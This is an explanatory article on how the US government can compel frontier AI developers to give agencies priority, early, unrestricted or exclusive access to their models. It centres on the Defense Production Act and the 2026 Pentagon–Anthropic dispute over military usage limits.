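# Government compulsion of AI developers to give state agencies priority or exclusive access to frontier models

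## What it means for a government to claim the most powerful AI models

Government compulsion of AI developers is the use of state power to obtain advanced AI models on terms that ordinary customers could not get. A government can buy these models as any company does. It can also demand to be served before other customers, to see a model before its release, to use it without the developer's rules, to hold its own copy, or to be the only user. In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, threatened to force the AI company Anthropic to lift limits on military use of its models. A few months later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users' access to two new models.

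The systems in dispute are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, translate, or sift intelligence reports, whereas older systems did one job each. A model is no longer at the frontier once better ones appear. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing such models in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by an engineer who spent a few years at a frontier laboratory and writes as jhallard, put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026 and said that the ranking among the American laboratories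 changed within weeks. A state that obtains today's best model will therefore soon find it outdated and want the next one too.

### Where a model runs

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has that file and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer.

Most customers never hold a copy of the model. They send requests to servers that the developer runs or rents, and the servers return answers. The developer keeps a good deal of control this way, since it can record requests, refuse some of them, change the model or close the account. OpenAI relied on that control when it contracted with the Pentagon. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI describes a "cloud-only deployment" with safety software that it runs and updates, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI also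 keeps its models off "edge devices", hardware in the field, where a model might end up in an autonomous weapon.

A model can also run inside the government's own networks. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. On such networks, the developer may find it harder to see what users do or to switch the model off. But the developer's contract still binds the agency, and the set-up need not let anyone copy or alter the weights. An agency that has the weights outright, without technical locks, can run as many copies as it has chips for and retrain the model to stop declining certain requests.

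President Donald Trump touched on this choice in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Even if a developer promises by contract to leave the system running, it can still disable the model while the model is on its servers. An agency that takes the instruction literally will therefore want the model on machines the developer cannot access.

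### Cheap copies, scarce computing capacity

Compulsory supply has mostly concerned physical goods. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, was first used for steel and ships in the Korean War, as jhallard notes, and later to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. When the state takes goods like these, somebody else has less, because steel that goes to a shipyard cannot also go into a bridge. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, costs almost nothing compared with training the model, and a copy in a government data centre leaves the developer's own copy intact.

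Priority access to a model is priority in using the computing capacity that runs it. This capacity is scarce because every answer ties up chips and electricity for a while, and laboratories compete for both. Suppose a developer can serve 1,000 units of demand an hour, while its commercial customers want 1,100 and an agency wants 300. If the developer divides its capacity in proportion to demand, the agency gets about 214 units and the others get 786. If the agency has priority, it gets all 300 and the others share 700. If the commercial customers wanted only 600 units, priority would make no difference, because the developer could meet all the demand.

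Exclusive access also requires barring the developer from serving anyone else. Such a ban can't make an open model exclusive, because the developer has already published the weights and other people have copies. (The administration's August framework for reviewing new models leaves open models out, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).) A ban on one company's model also achieves little if a rival offers a similar one. Anthropic made this complaint about the June order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the capability that had apparently alarmed officials was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

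### The ladder of demands

The weakest demand a government can make is for priority access. The developer must serve the state first but may still serve other customers, and its own rules stay in force. Other customers are worse off only when capacity runs short.

The next arrangement is early access, in which the state receives a model before its release to others. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary version for "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to "trusted partners", organisations that may use it ahead of general release. Early access is exclusive access with an end date. It gives the state a head start if the developer sets that date, but officials who can keep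 moving the date control the release.

A state may also demand use without the developer's restrictions. Developers attach a usage policy, contractual rules on what customers may do with a model, and Amodei wanted to keep two exceptions to military use, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use", which would leave the law as the only limit. Removing the restrictions from the contract may not be enough. In a thought experiment, jhallard has the Pentagon win the contract dispute and then find that the model still refuses requests, because the developer trained the refusals into the weights. To satisfy the Pentagon, the developer would then have to make a different model, so the state would be demanding work as well as access.

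Possession of the weights is stronger still, since the developer cannot monitor what happens to the file and has no practical way to get it back. But the state still needs chips to run the model, and in the June memorandum Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for computing resources, including high-security AI facilities. The copy also becomes outdated. In jhallard's scenario, a system the government obtains by compulsion falls behind the best closed models within a quarter.

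The strongest claim is exclusive access, under which only the state and those it approves may use a model. Officials who decide who may use a model hold this kind of power even if they never run it themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

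A higher-ranked demand does not always include the lower ones. A state could be the sole user of a model that still runs on the developer's servers under the developer's rules, or hold the weights of a model that anyone can pay to use. The ranking roughly reflects how much each demand takes from the developer and everyone else.

### How a state obtains access

Any of these demands can reach a company in four ways, which differ mainly in what the company risks by refusing.

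Refusing a binding order breaks the law. The standard American example is a rated order under the Defense Production Act. A supplier must accept it and fill it before unrated orders.

A company can refuse a contract condition if it is willing to lose the business. Trump relied on such conditions in the June memorandum, telling agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year.

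A licence requirement makes a company ask permission for something it could otherwise do freely, such as letting foreigners use its model. Officials can then refuse or attach conditions. American export law lets the Commerce Department impose this requirement on a single company in private, through an "is-informed letter", a notice that a stated item or transaction needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the statute behind these letters as the most likely basis for the June order against Anthropic, though the government never published the order or its legal grounds.

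The last way is an informal request backed by a threat. No rule obliges the company to agree, but officials say or hint that refusing will harm it elsewhere. In real disputes, governments combine these methods. In February, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract condition and threatened to issue a binding order and designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused. That designation bars a supplier from federal contracts, or restricts its role in them, on security grounds.

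### Purchase, testing and nationalisation

In an ordinary purchase, either side can decline and lose only that deal. Compulsion begins when the government makes refusal more damaging by using powers that no private customer has.

An agency that tests a model for safety wants to learn what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, rather than to use the model for its own work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic also had the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute attack the safeguards of its Fable 5 model in the weeks before launch. The same access can serve for both testing and use, and the June executive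 order does not separate the two. The White House, in a post that PBS quoted in *Trump signs executive order*, described the process as a way to "strengthen the government's own cyber defenses", which goes beyond testing.

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of the company or its assets, along with the debts and the payroll. A government can make every demand on the ladder without taking ownership from the shareholders. jhallard treats control of a laboratory as a later stage than access, and expects it to be self-defeating because the researchers and investors who kept the company at the frontier would leave. This is one engineer's informed guess, and no government has tried to take control of a frontier laboratory.

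### Two test cases

Suppose an agency buys 30 per cent of a developer's capacity at the market price. In the earlier example, it would take 300 of the 1,000 units and leave 700 for other customers, the same as under a priority order. This is still a purchase, because the developer could have refused or held out for more, and another buyer could have outbid the agency. It would be compulsion if the agency had a legal right to the 300 units whatever anyone else offered. Even so, a company that sells nearly a third of its capacity to one buyer will find it hard to turn down that buyer's next contract condition.

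It is harder to tell a request from an order when an agency asks for a 30-day head start on each new model and also decides on licences the developer needs. The developer can formally refuse. If published criteria govern the licences and a court can review the decisions, compliance remains voluntary. But if officials have wide discretion and give no reasons, a careful company will treat the request as an order, even though nobody has made a threat.

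The United States came close to that arrangement in June. In the executive order, Trump ruled out using its section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department, which has a consulting role in the order's framework, used its export powers against Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat behind that request. The sequence of events is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had given government testers access before its launch, so Commerce was not visibly punishing a refusal to share. The rules that might settle the question are secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a seven-page framework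 that the government is withholding in full, partly on national security grounds.

### Timeline of 2026

- **24 February:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).
- **27 February:** Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth orders the supply chain risk designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).
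- **2 June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary early access of up to 30 days.
- **5 June:** Trump issues NSPM-11, on AI in national security agencies.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone.
- **30 June:** Anthropic announces that Commerce has lifted the controls, in a notice that Willison (2026) quotes.
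- **3 August:** A White House official says the voluntary framework is complete but does not disclose its contents, as reported in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

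## Priority: putting government orders first

A U.S. agency that wants to be served before other customers can rely on Title I of the Defense Production Act. Its main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a) (*Priority in contracts and orders*), lets the president require a company to accept contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform them ahead of its other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, a broader power that matters mainly for exclusive access.

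The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the priority power as queue-jumping. Applied to AI, it puts the government at the front of the queue for a developer's application programming interface, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model, but the agency gets the same product as everyone else. Rozenshtein regards this authority as well established. In the Pentagon's February dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth wanted different terms rather than faster service.

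### Who can place a rated order

Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama issued in 2012, delegates the president's power to issue these orders to several departments, each responsible for certain resources. Health and Human Services is responsible for health resources, for example, and the Defense Department for water. Commerce is responsible for "all other materials, services, and facilities", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations, so AI falls to it by default.

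Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, does this job. The bureau runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules at 15 C.F.R. part 700, and lets the Defense Department and a few other agencies place rated orders themselves. In 2009, Congress required published standards for the system, and the bureau rewrote the rules to supply them in its *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014).

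A rated order has four parts: a priority rating, a required delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the order is "certified for national defense use" and that the supplier must follow the regulations. Even a very senior official who phones a laboratory and asks to be served first has not placed a rated order.

Private companies place rated orders too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, a supplier that needs something from another company to fill a rated order must pass the rating on. A developer might therefore receive its first rated order from a defence contractor that has built intelligence software on the developer's model. If the developer needed more servers to fill the order, it would have to pass the rating to the cloud company that rents them out. That company may also serve rival laboratories, which could then lose computing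 time to the rated order.

### DO and DX ratings

There are two ratings, DO and DX. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier gives precedence to the one due for delivery first. If both are due on the same day, the order received first goes ahead.

The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body for defence contractors, hosts a short guide to the system, *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*. According to the guide, the Defense Department puts DO ratings on the "vast majority" of its contracts, while the Secretary of Defense has given the DX rating to very few programmes. Priority orders are thus routine in military buying, and Rozenshtein adds that the department regularly uses them for software and IT services. If the Pentagon follows its usual practice, its contracts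 with AI developers may already carry a DO rating, which would have no visible effect until the developer ran short of capacity.

### Accepting or rejecting the order

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must give written reasons for a rejection. In emergencies, the order can set a shorter limit.

Acceptance is the default. The supplier may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. The agency still pays, so a rated order is a forced sale at the usual price. (Whether a company could claim anything further is a matter of constitutional law and comes up with the other legal challenges.)

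Under the rules on acceptance and rejection in the Code of Federal Regulations, a supplier must reject a rated order for a date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It must also reject a DO order that would delay any rated order it has already accepted, and a DX order that would delay an earlier DX order. These rules protect government orders already accepted, but not commercial ones. A conflict with unrated work is not a valid reason to reject a rated order, so a developer cannot refuse one because commercial customers are using all its servers.

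The supplier may also choose to reject an order on any of five grounds. Two are of little use to an AI developer. One applies when a private buyer already makes the item itself, and the other when accepting the order would violate another Commerce order. The other three grounds could matter a good deal.

A supplier may refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". It is unclear whether a usage policy is such a term, which matters most when the government demands the model without the policy. A supplier may also refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Most closed developers sell answers from their models but not the weights, so they would likely reject an order for a copy of the weights on this ground. Anthropic would find it harder to reject an order for a model on the government's classified networks, since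 it has already supplied one.

The third ground for refusing an order covers items a company makes only for its own use. The company may refuse if it has filled no orders for the item in two years. If it has sold some, a version of the rule published by FEMA, the federal emergency agency, requires it to accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in that period. The drafters were thinking of factories that make their own parts, but AI laboratories also keep models for internal use, sometimes for months, and a developer could argue that the exception covers an unreleased model. That argument would weaken once the developer had sold access to a few partners. The dispute would then be about how to measure the "quantity" of a model, and computing time seems the most natural measure.

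All three grounds are weaker than they look because, as Rozenshtein notes, they apply only if Commerce does not direct otherwise. A developer that relies on one is therefore relying partly on Commerce, which runs the system, not to override it.

### What happens to other customers

A supplier must rearrange its schedule only as much as needed to deliver rated orders on time. When capacity runs short, it must divert work from unrated customers, even work already in progress.

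Suppose that a developer can serve 100 units of demand at once and has sold 90 of them to commercial customers (the numbers are invented). It then receives a DX order for 10 units and a DO order for 25. It fills the DX order first and then the DO order, which leaves 65 units for its commercial customers, 25 fewer than they bought. If the developer cuts every customer's service by the same proportion, each loses about 28 per cent. If it had sold all 100 units beforehand, with no spare capacity, each would have lost 35 per cent.

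The difference between the DX and DO ratings doesn't matter here because the developer can easily fill both orders. If the DX order were for 80 units instead, only 20 would be left for the DO order, which is for 25, and other customers would get nothing.

Equal sharing is only an assumption, since the regulations rank unrated orders below rated ones but not against each other. The developer can therefore choose whose access to cut, subject to its contracts. If 30 of the 90 commercial units go to people who use the model for free, the developer could take all 25 units from them and none from paying customers. Unlike a steel mill, it could also slow its answers down or send some requests to a smaller, cheaper model. A priority order might then make the public's chatbot slightly worse, with no announcement or obvious cause.

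The rules fit computing time awkwardly because it cannot be stockpiled, whereas a manufacturer can work through the night to have goods ready by the delivery date. A rated order for a model is closer to a reservation, and agencies will be tempted to reserve enough for their busiest day. An agency that reserves 25 units for a crisis may use only five on an ordinary day. Since the developer has to displace other customers only when delivery requires it, the sensible reading is that it may sell the idle 20 until the agency needs them, though a cautious contracting officer might still want them kept free.

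### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Wilfully violating the rules is a crime. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), which the chip manufacturer wrote for its suppliers, lists the maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Part of the system also rests on the Selective Service Act, which has a maximum penalty of a $50,000 fine and three years in prison. The fines are trivial for a company that spends billions on chips, but the risk of prison may deter its executives.

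The bigger threat is an injunction, a court order to comply. SkyWater gives the example of an order to stop all other work until the supplier has completed its rated orders. For a developer, that would mean suspending service to every commercial customer for a time. A court would presumably hesitate to go that far when the developer could fill the order by displacing a quarter of those customers, but the possibility gives the government considerably more leverage than the fine does.

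The Act protects developers from liability to customers who lose service because of a government order. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, no one is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the first example above, a bank that lost 28 per cent of its service could not recover damages for the cut, though it could switch providers when its contract ended.

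The protection depends on compliance, however. If the developer needed 25 units to fill the order but took 40, it would struggle to attribute the other 15 to the order. When an agency informally asks to go first, the developer also has a reason to request a formal rated order, because that would make its defence against customers much simpler.

### Does a model fit the Act's definitions?

For priority access, a developer would have a weak argument that software on a server lies outside the Act, even though Congress wrote it in 1950 with factories in mind. The priorities clause of section 4511(a) covers "contracts or orders" without saying what the contracts must be for. The phrase "materials, services, and facilities" appears in the allocation clause. On the text alone, the government has to show a contract that promotes the national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include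 homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as the armed forces.

The definitions still matter, because the executive order and the regulations divide authority by type of resource. Access to a model fits most easily under "services", which the Act defines to include effort needed for national defence programmes and activities. A developer makes such an effort when it runs servers and returns answers to an agency. Computing time alone also fits under "services". It may also count as use of a "facility", since that definition covers buildings, including data centres, and services relating to their use.

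The weights are harder to classify. "Materials" include products, components and items of supply, along with technical information ancillary to their use. A file of weights could be a product, but a developer that has never sold the file might argue that it is more like a factory's design than something the factory makes. That developer would have a stronger objection under the rule on items it does not supply.

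A "critical technology item" is a material that uses or derives from a technology the president has designated as essential to the national defence. A model could qualify after such a designation. The government doesn't need the label to be served first, but might want it to compel a company to supply a changed product. Rozenshtein points out that "services" include developing a critical technology item, so officials could argue that retraining a model is a service they can order.

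The duties to accept an order and to put it first both explicitly exclude employment contracts. The government can order a laboratory to serve a model, but it cannot use this power to make an engineer work for the laboratory or the government. If the people who keep the servers running resign, the company must still fill the rated order and find others to do the work. A few resignations will not matter much for a service that customers already use. They matter more when the state wants something new that only a few researchers may know how to build.

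Section 4511(b) adds a condition for using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Trump made such a finding for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020. An agency that only wants its own order filled first does not need these findings under the statute's wording, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents them as a condition for any use of Title I.

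### The earlier use of the Act on AI: reports without access

The government had applied the Act to AI developers before the dispute with Anthropic, but under a different title. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. Section 4.2 relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the government gather information from industry. It required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training activities, their handling of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

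Biden's order required developers to give the government reports, including on how they protected their model weights. It did not require them to hand over the weights, or to serve agencies first or at all. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans still attacked the reporting requirement as overreach.

He thinks the precedent has made it harder since 2023 for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI. But a duty to report under Title VII does little to establish that the government can compel supply under Title I, which has its own wording and limits. The precedent hardly matters for priority access, because years of rated orders for software and IT services are much more relevant. It would matter more if a company argued that AI is so new that Congress could not have meant the Act to cover it.

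### When the Act expires

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for months at a time. In December 2025, the annual defence bill moved its expiry from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law then moved it to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on 2 September, after the Senate passed it 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

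The expiry date is therefore 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, Congress had no deal to replace the stopgap. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the two chambers still pursuing different plans on 7 December, neither of which was law. The Senate was preparing a large year-end package that could include the annual defence bill, which Congress had used to extend the Act a year earlier. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Given the recent pattern, another short extension seems most likely.

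The deadline is awkward for the administration because Trump cited the Act in September as evidence that the government already has the power to rein in AI threats (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

Parts of the system would survive a lapse. The protection from customers' lawsuits is permanent, and the Selective Service Act provides a separate basis for some military orders. But that law covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces and for the Energy Department's work. A rated order for missile parts could probably continue under it, but an order for access to a model on a developer's servers would be much easier to challenge because that access is a service.

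A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would renew the Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April, but in August it still had no companion bill in the Senate, and it will die if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. The bill would allow the president to use the priorities power only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he has declared, or a public health emergency. This would significantly change the Pentagon's everyday rated orders, because officials would have to connect each one to a declared emergency. It would do less to restrain a president set on getting priority access to a model, since he could declare the emergency himself.

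## Compelled supply on terms the company refuses

A priority order under the Defense Production Act gets an agency the same product sooner. In February 2026, the Pentagon already had Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks, but wanted to use it without two limits that Anthropic had written into the contract. The government's power under the Act to make a company drop such limits is much less certain than its power to require faster delivery.

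### The dispute up to the deadline

Hegseth set the new terms on 9 January, in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave as their makers intended.

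Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating since autumn 2025 over a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's lawsuit, set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

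In his statement of 26 February, Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical. He had offered the Pentagon joint research on reliability, but it had not accepted. On surveillance, he objected to gaps in the law. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life.

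Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and Anthropic have until 5:01 pm to reach a deal*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say at all. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, complained in February of companies that sell AI to the department and then "don't let it do Department of War things", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If so, this is the Pentagon's best practical point, because a commander can't wait for a software supplier to answer during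 an operation.

Parnell and Amodei were partly arguing about different things. If the law already forbids mass surveillance, as Parnell said, a contract clause against it would add very little restriction on the military. But Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law allows, which a promise of "lawful use" does not prevent.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Claude was then the only model on the military's most sensitive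 systems, and an official told reporters before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act. In a public ultimatum on 26 February, Parnell mentioned only termination and the risk designation, which the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Durango Herald, took as a sign that officials were backing away from the Act. Anthropic refused the same day, and on 27 February Trump and Hegseth barred it from government work instead. Hegseth still wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in that period. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that neither man cited a statute.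 No one needed to test whether the government could compel the company to keep supplying its models, because Amodei had already offered to keep them available for as long as the Pentagon required.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expected a company facing a formal order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. But Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed a company's behaviour. The threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether the threat worked.

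Accounts of the threat differ on what Anthropic would have to do, and the difference matters legally. Heck understood the threat as an order to supply Claude without the contractual restrictions. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, "without any safeguards". Rozenshtein treats these as separate demands because the first changes the contract and the second changes the product.

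### The same model without the usage policy

For the first demand, the government would start from section 4511(a), which lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of defence contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Anthropic was plainly capable, since it was already supplying Claude, and it would not have to build anything new. Judge Lin described the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude without the policy is therefore the same set of weights under a different contract. The government would argue that if the president can make a company sell a product it already sells, he can make Anthropic sell Claude without the policy.

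Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it offers Claude to no one without them. It could then reject a rated order on two of the grounds listed in 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), that it does not supply the item and that the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale.

The ground about terms of sale fits better because a usage policy looks a lot like a term of sale, while the same model is hard to describe as a different item. The two disputed restrictions had also been in the military's version of the policy from the start. The government could reply that Anthropic had relaxed much of the rest of the policy for this one customer, so its terms appeared negotiable. Commerce can also override either ground.

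The statute's text gives Anthropic a stronger argument. The president may compel a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which ties this power to getting the government's orders filled first. On this reading, Congress wanted to stop suppliers from avoiding the priority requirement by refusing government orders, not to let the president dictate every term of the contract.

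The government would probably then turn to the allocation clause, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary for national defence. One condition could be that the developer place no limits on lawful use. A company would answer that the conditions concern how the government shares out scarce goods, and that letting the president write any term into any sale would make the rest of the Act almost unnecessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper, so neither reading has been tested much.

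Bullock thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open, but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. A defence consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue that the Act covers commercially available products but not software custom-built for the government. That argument looks weak, because the Pentagon routinely places rated orders for weapons that no private customer can buy.

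Such an order would have changed less in practice than the dispute suggests. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or switch it off once it was running on military systems. The Pentagon could therefore already have used the model for either purpose the contract forbade. With an order, that use would no longer have been a breach, but the main benefit to the Pentagon would have been securing later models on the same terms.

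### A model retrained to stop refusing

The government would need a longer argument to compel retraining. The president would first designate frontier AI as an essential technology, so that retraining Claude would count as developing a "critical technology item", one of the services the Act covers. He could then order Anthropic to do the retraining, even though it had never offered this service. The Act lets him require any person capable of performing a contract to perform it, and Anthropic is obviously capable of retraining its own model.

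Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security read the law broadly, as letting the government make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker thinks the text does not go that far. If Congress had meant to compel such contracts, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

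Rozenshtein sees partial support for Baker in section 700.13(c), which lets a supplier refuse such orders unless Commerce directs otherwise. If the Act protected suppliers from these orders, Commerce could not remove that protection, so the rule's drafters presumably thought the Act allowed the government to compel orders that suppliers can refuse by default.

Anthropic would say that a retrained Claude is a new product. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model to replace the old one. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, a law firm's analysis (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), argues that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it creates "a fundamentally different system" that behaves unpredictably.

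Both points are too broad. Every version of Claude has new weights, including the ones the Pentagon wants within a month of release, and nobody would call each new version a product that Anthropic does not supply. Lee and colleagues also describe Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, which Anthropic had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) to have fewer restrictions. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make it usable for the agency. The government could therefore describe retraining as a service that Anthropic already performs.

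Still, adjusting a model for a health agency is different from removing safeguards that the company thinks essential. Anthropic would probably have the stronger argument here, especially if a court shared Baker's view of the text. It could also claim that training is a form of speech, a constitutional question that comes up with the other legal challenges.

### What the tariff decision adds

Baker's demand for clear wording resembles the major questions doctrine, under which courts will not read a statute as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine would count against forced retraining. He also says the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, but this overstates how many justices relied on it.

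The decision was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), issued four days before Hegseth met Amodei. Six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. As the law firm Venable (2026) explains, they agreed that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax. Only three of them, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three, Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, did not join those parts of the opinion, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

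The reasoning that won six votes matters more for a dispute over AI. A majority read a broad verb narrowly, even in a statute written for emergencies, and Anthropic could ask a court to read "conditions" or "services" just as narrowly. But the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compelled contracts, whereas the emergency statute does not mention tariffs. Roberts also stressed Congress's control over taxation, and an order to retrain a model raises no revenue.

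The government would add that an order to one company is too small to raise a major question. A developer would reply that a president who can make one company redesign its product could do the same to any manufacturer. The government could also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who suggested in 2025 that the major questions doctrine does not apply to the president's national security powers. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to emergency tariffs anyway, but an order to equip the military would be a more direct use of those powers. The doctrine makes forced retraining harder to defend but barely affects priority access, which Congress has explicitly permitted.

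### Apple and the All Writs Act

The FBI made a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when it asked American courts to order Apple to help unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, Apple would have had to write new software to weaken the phone's protections. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century statute that lets courts issue orders they need to exercise powers they already have. The Act fills procedural gaps but does not authorise the government to compel production. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

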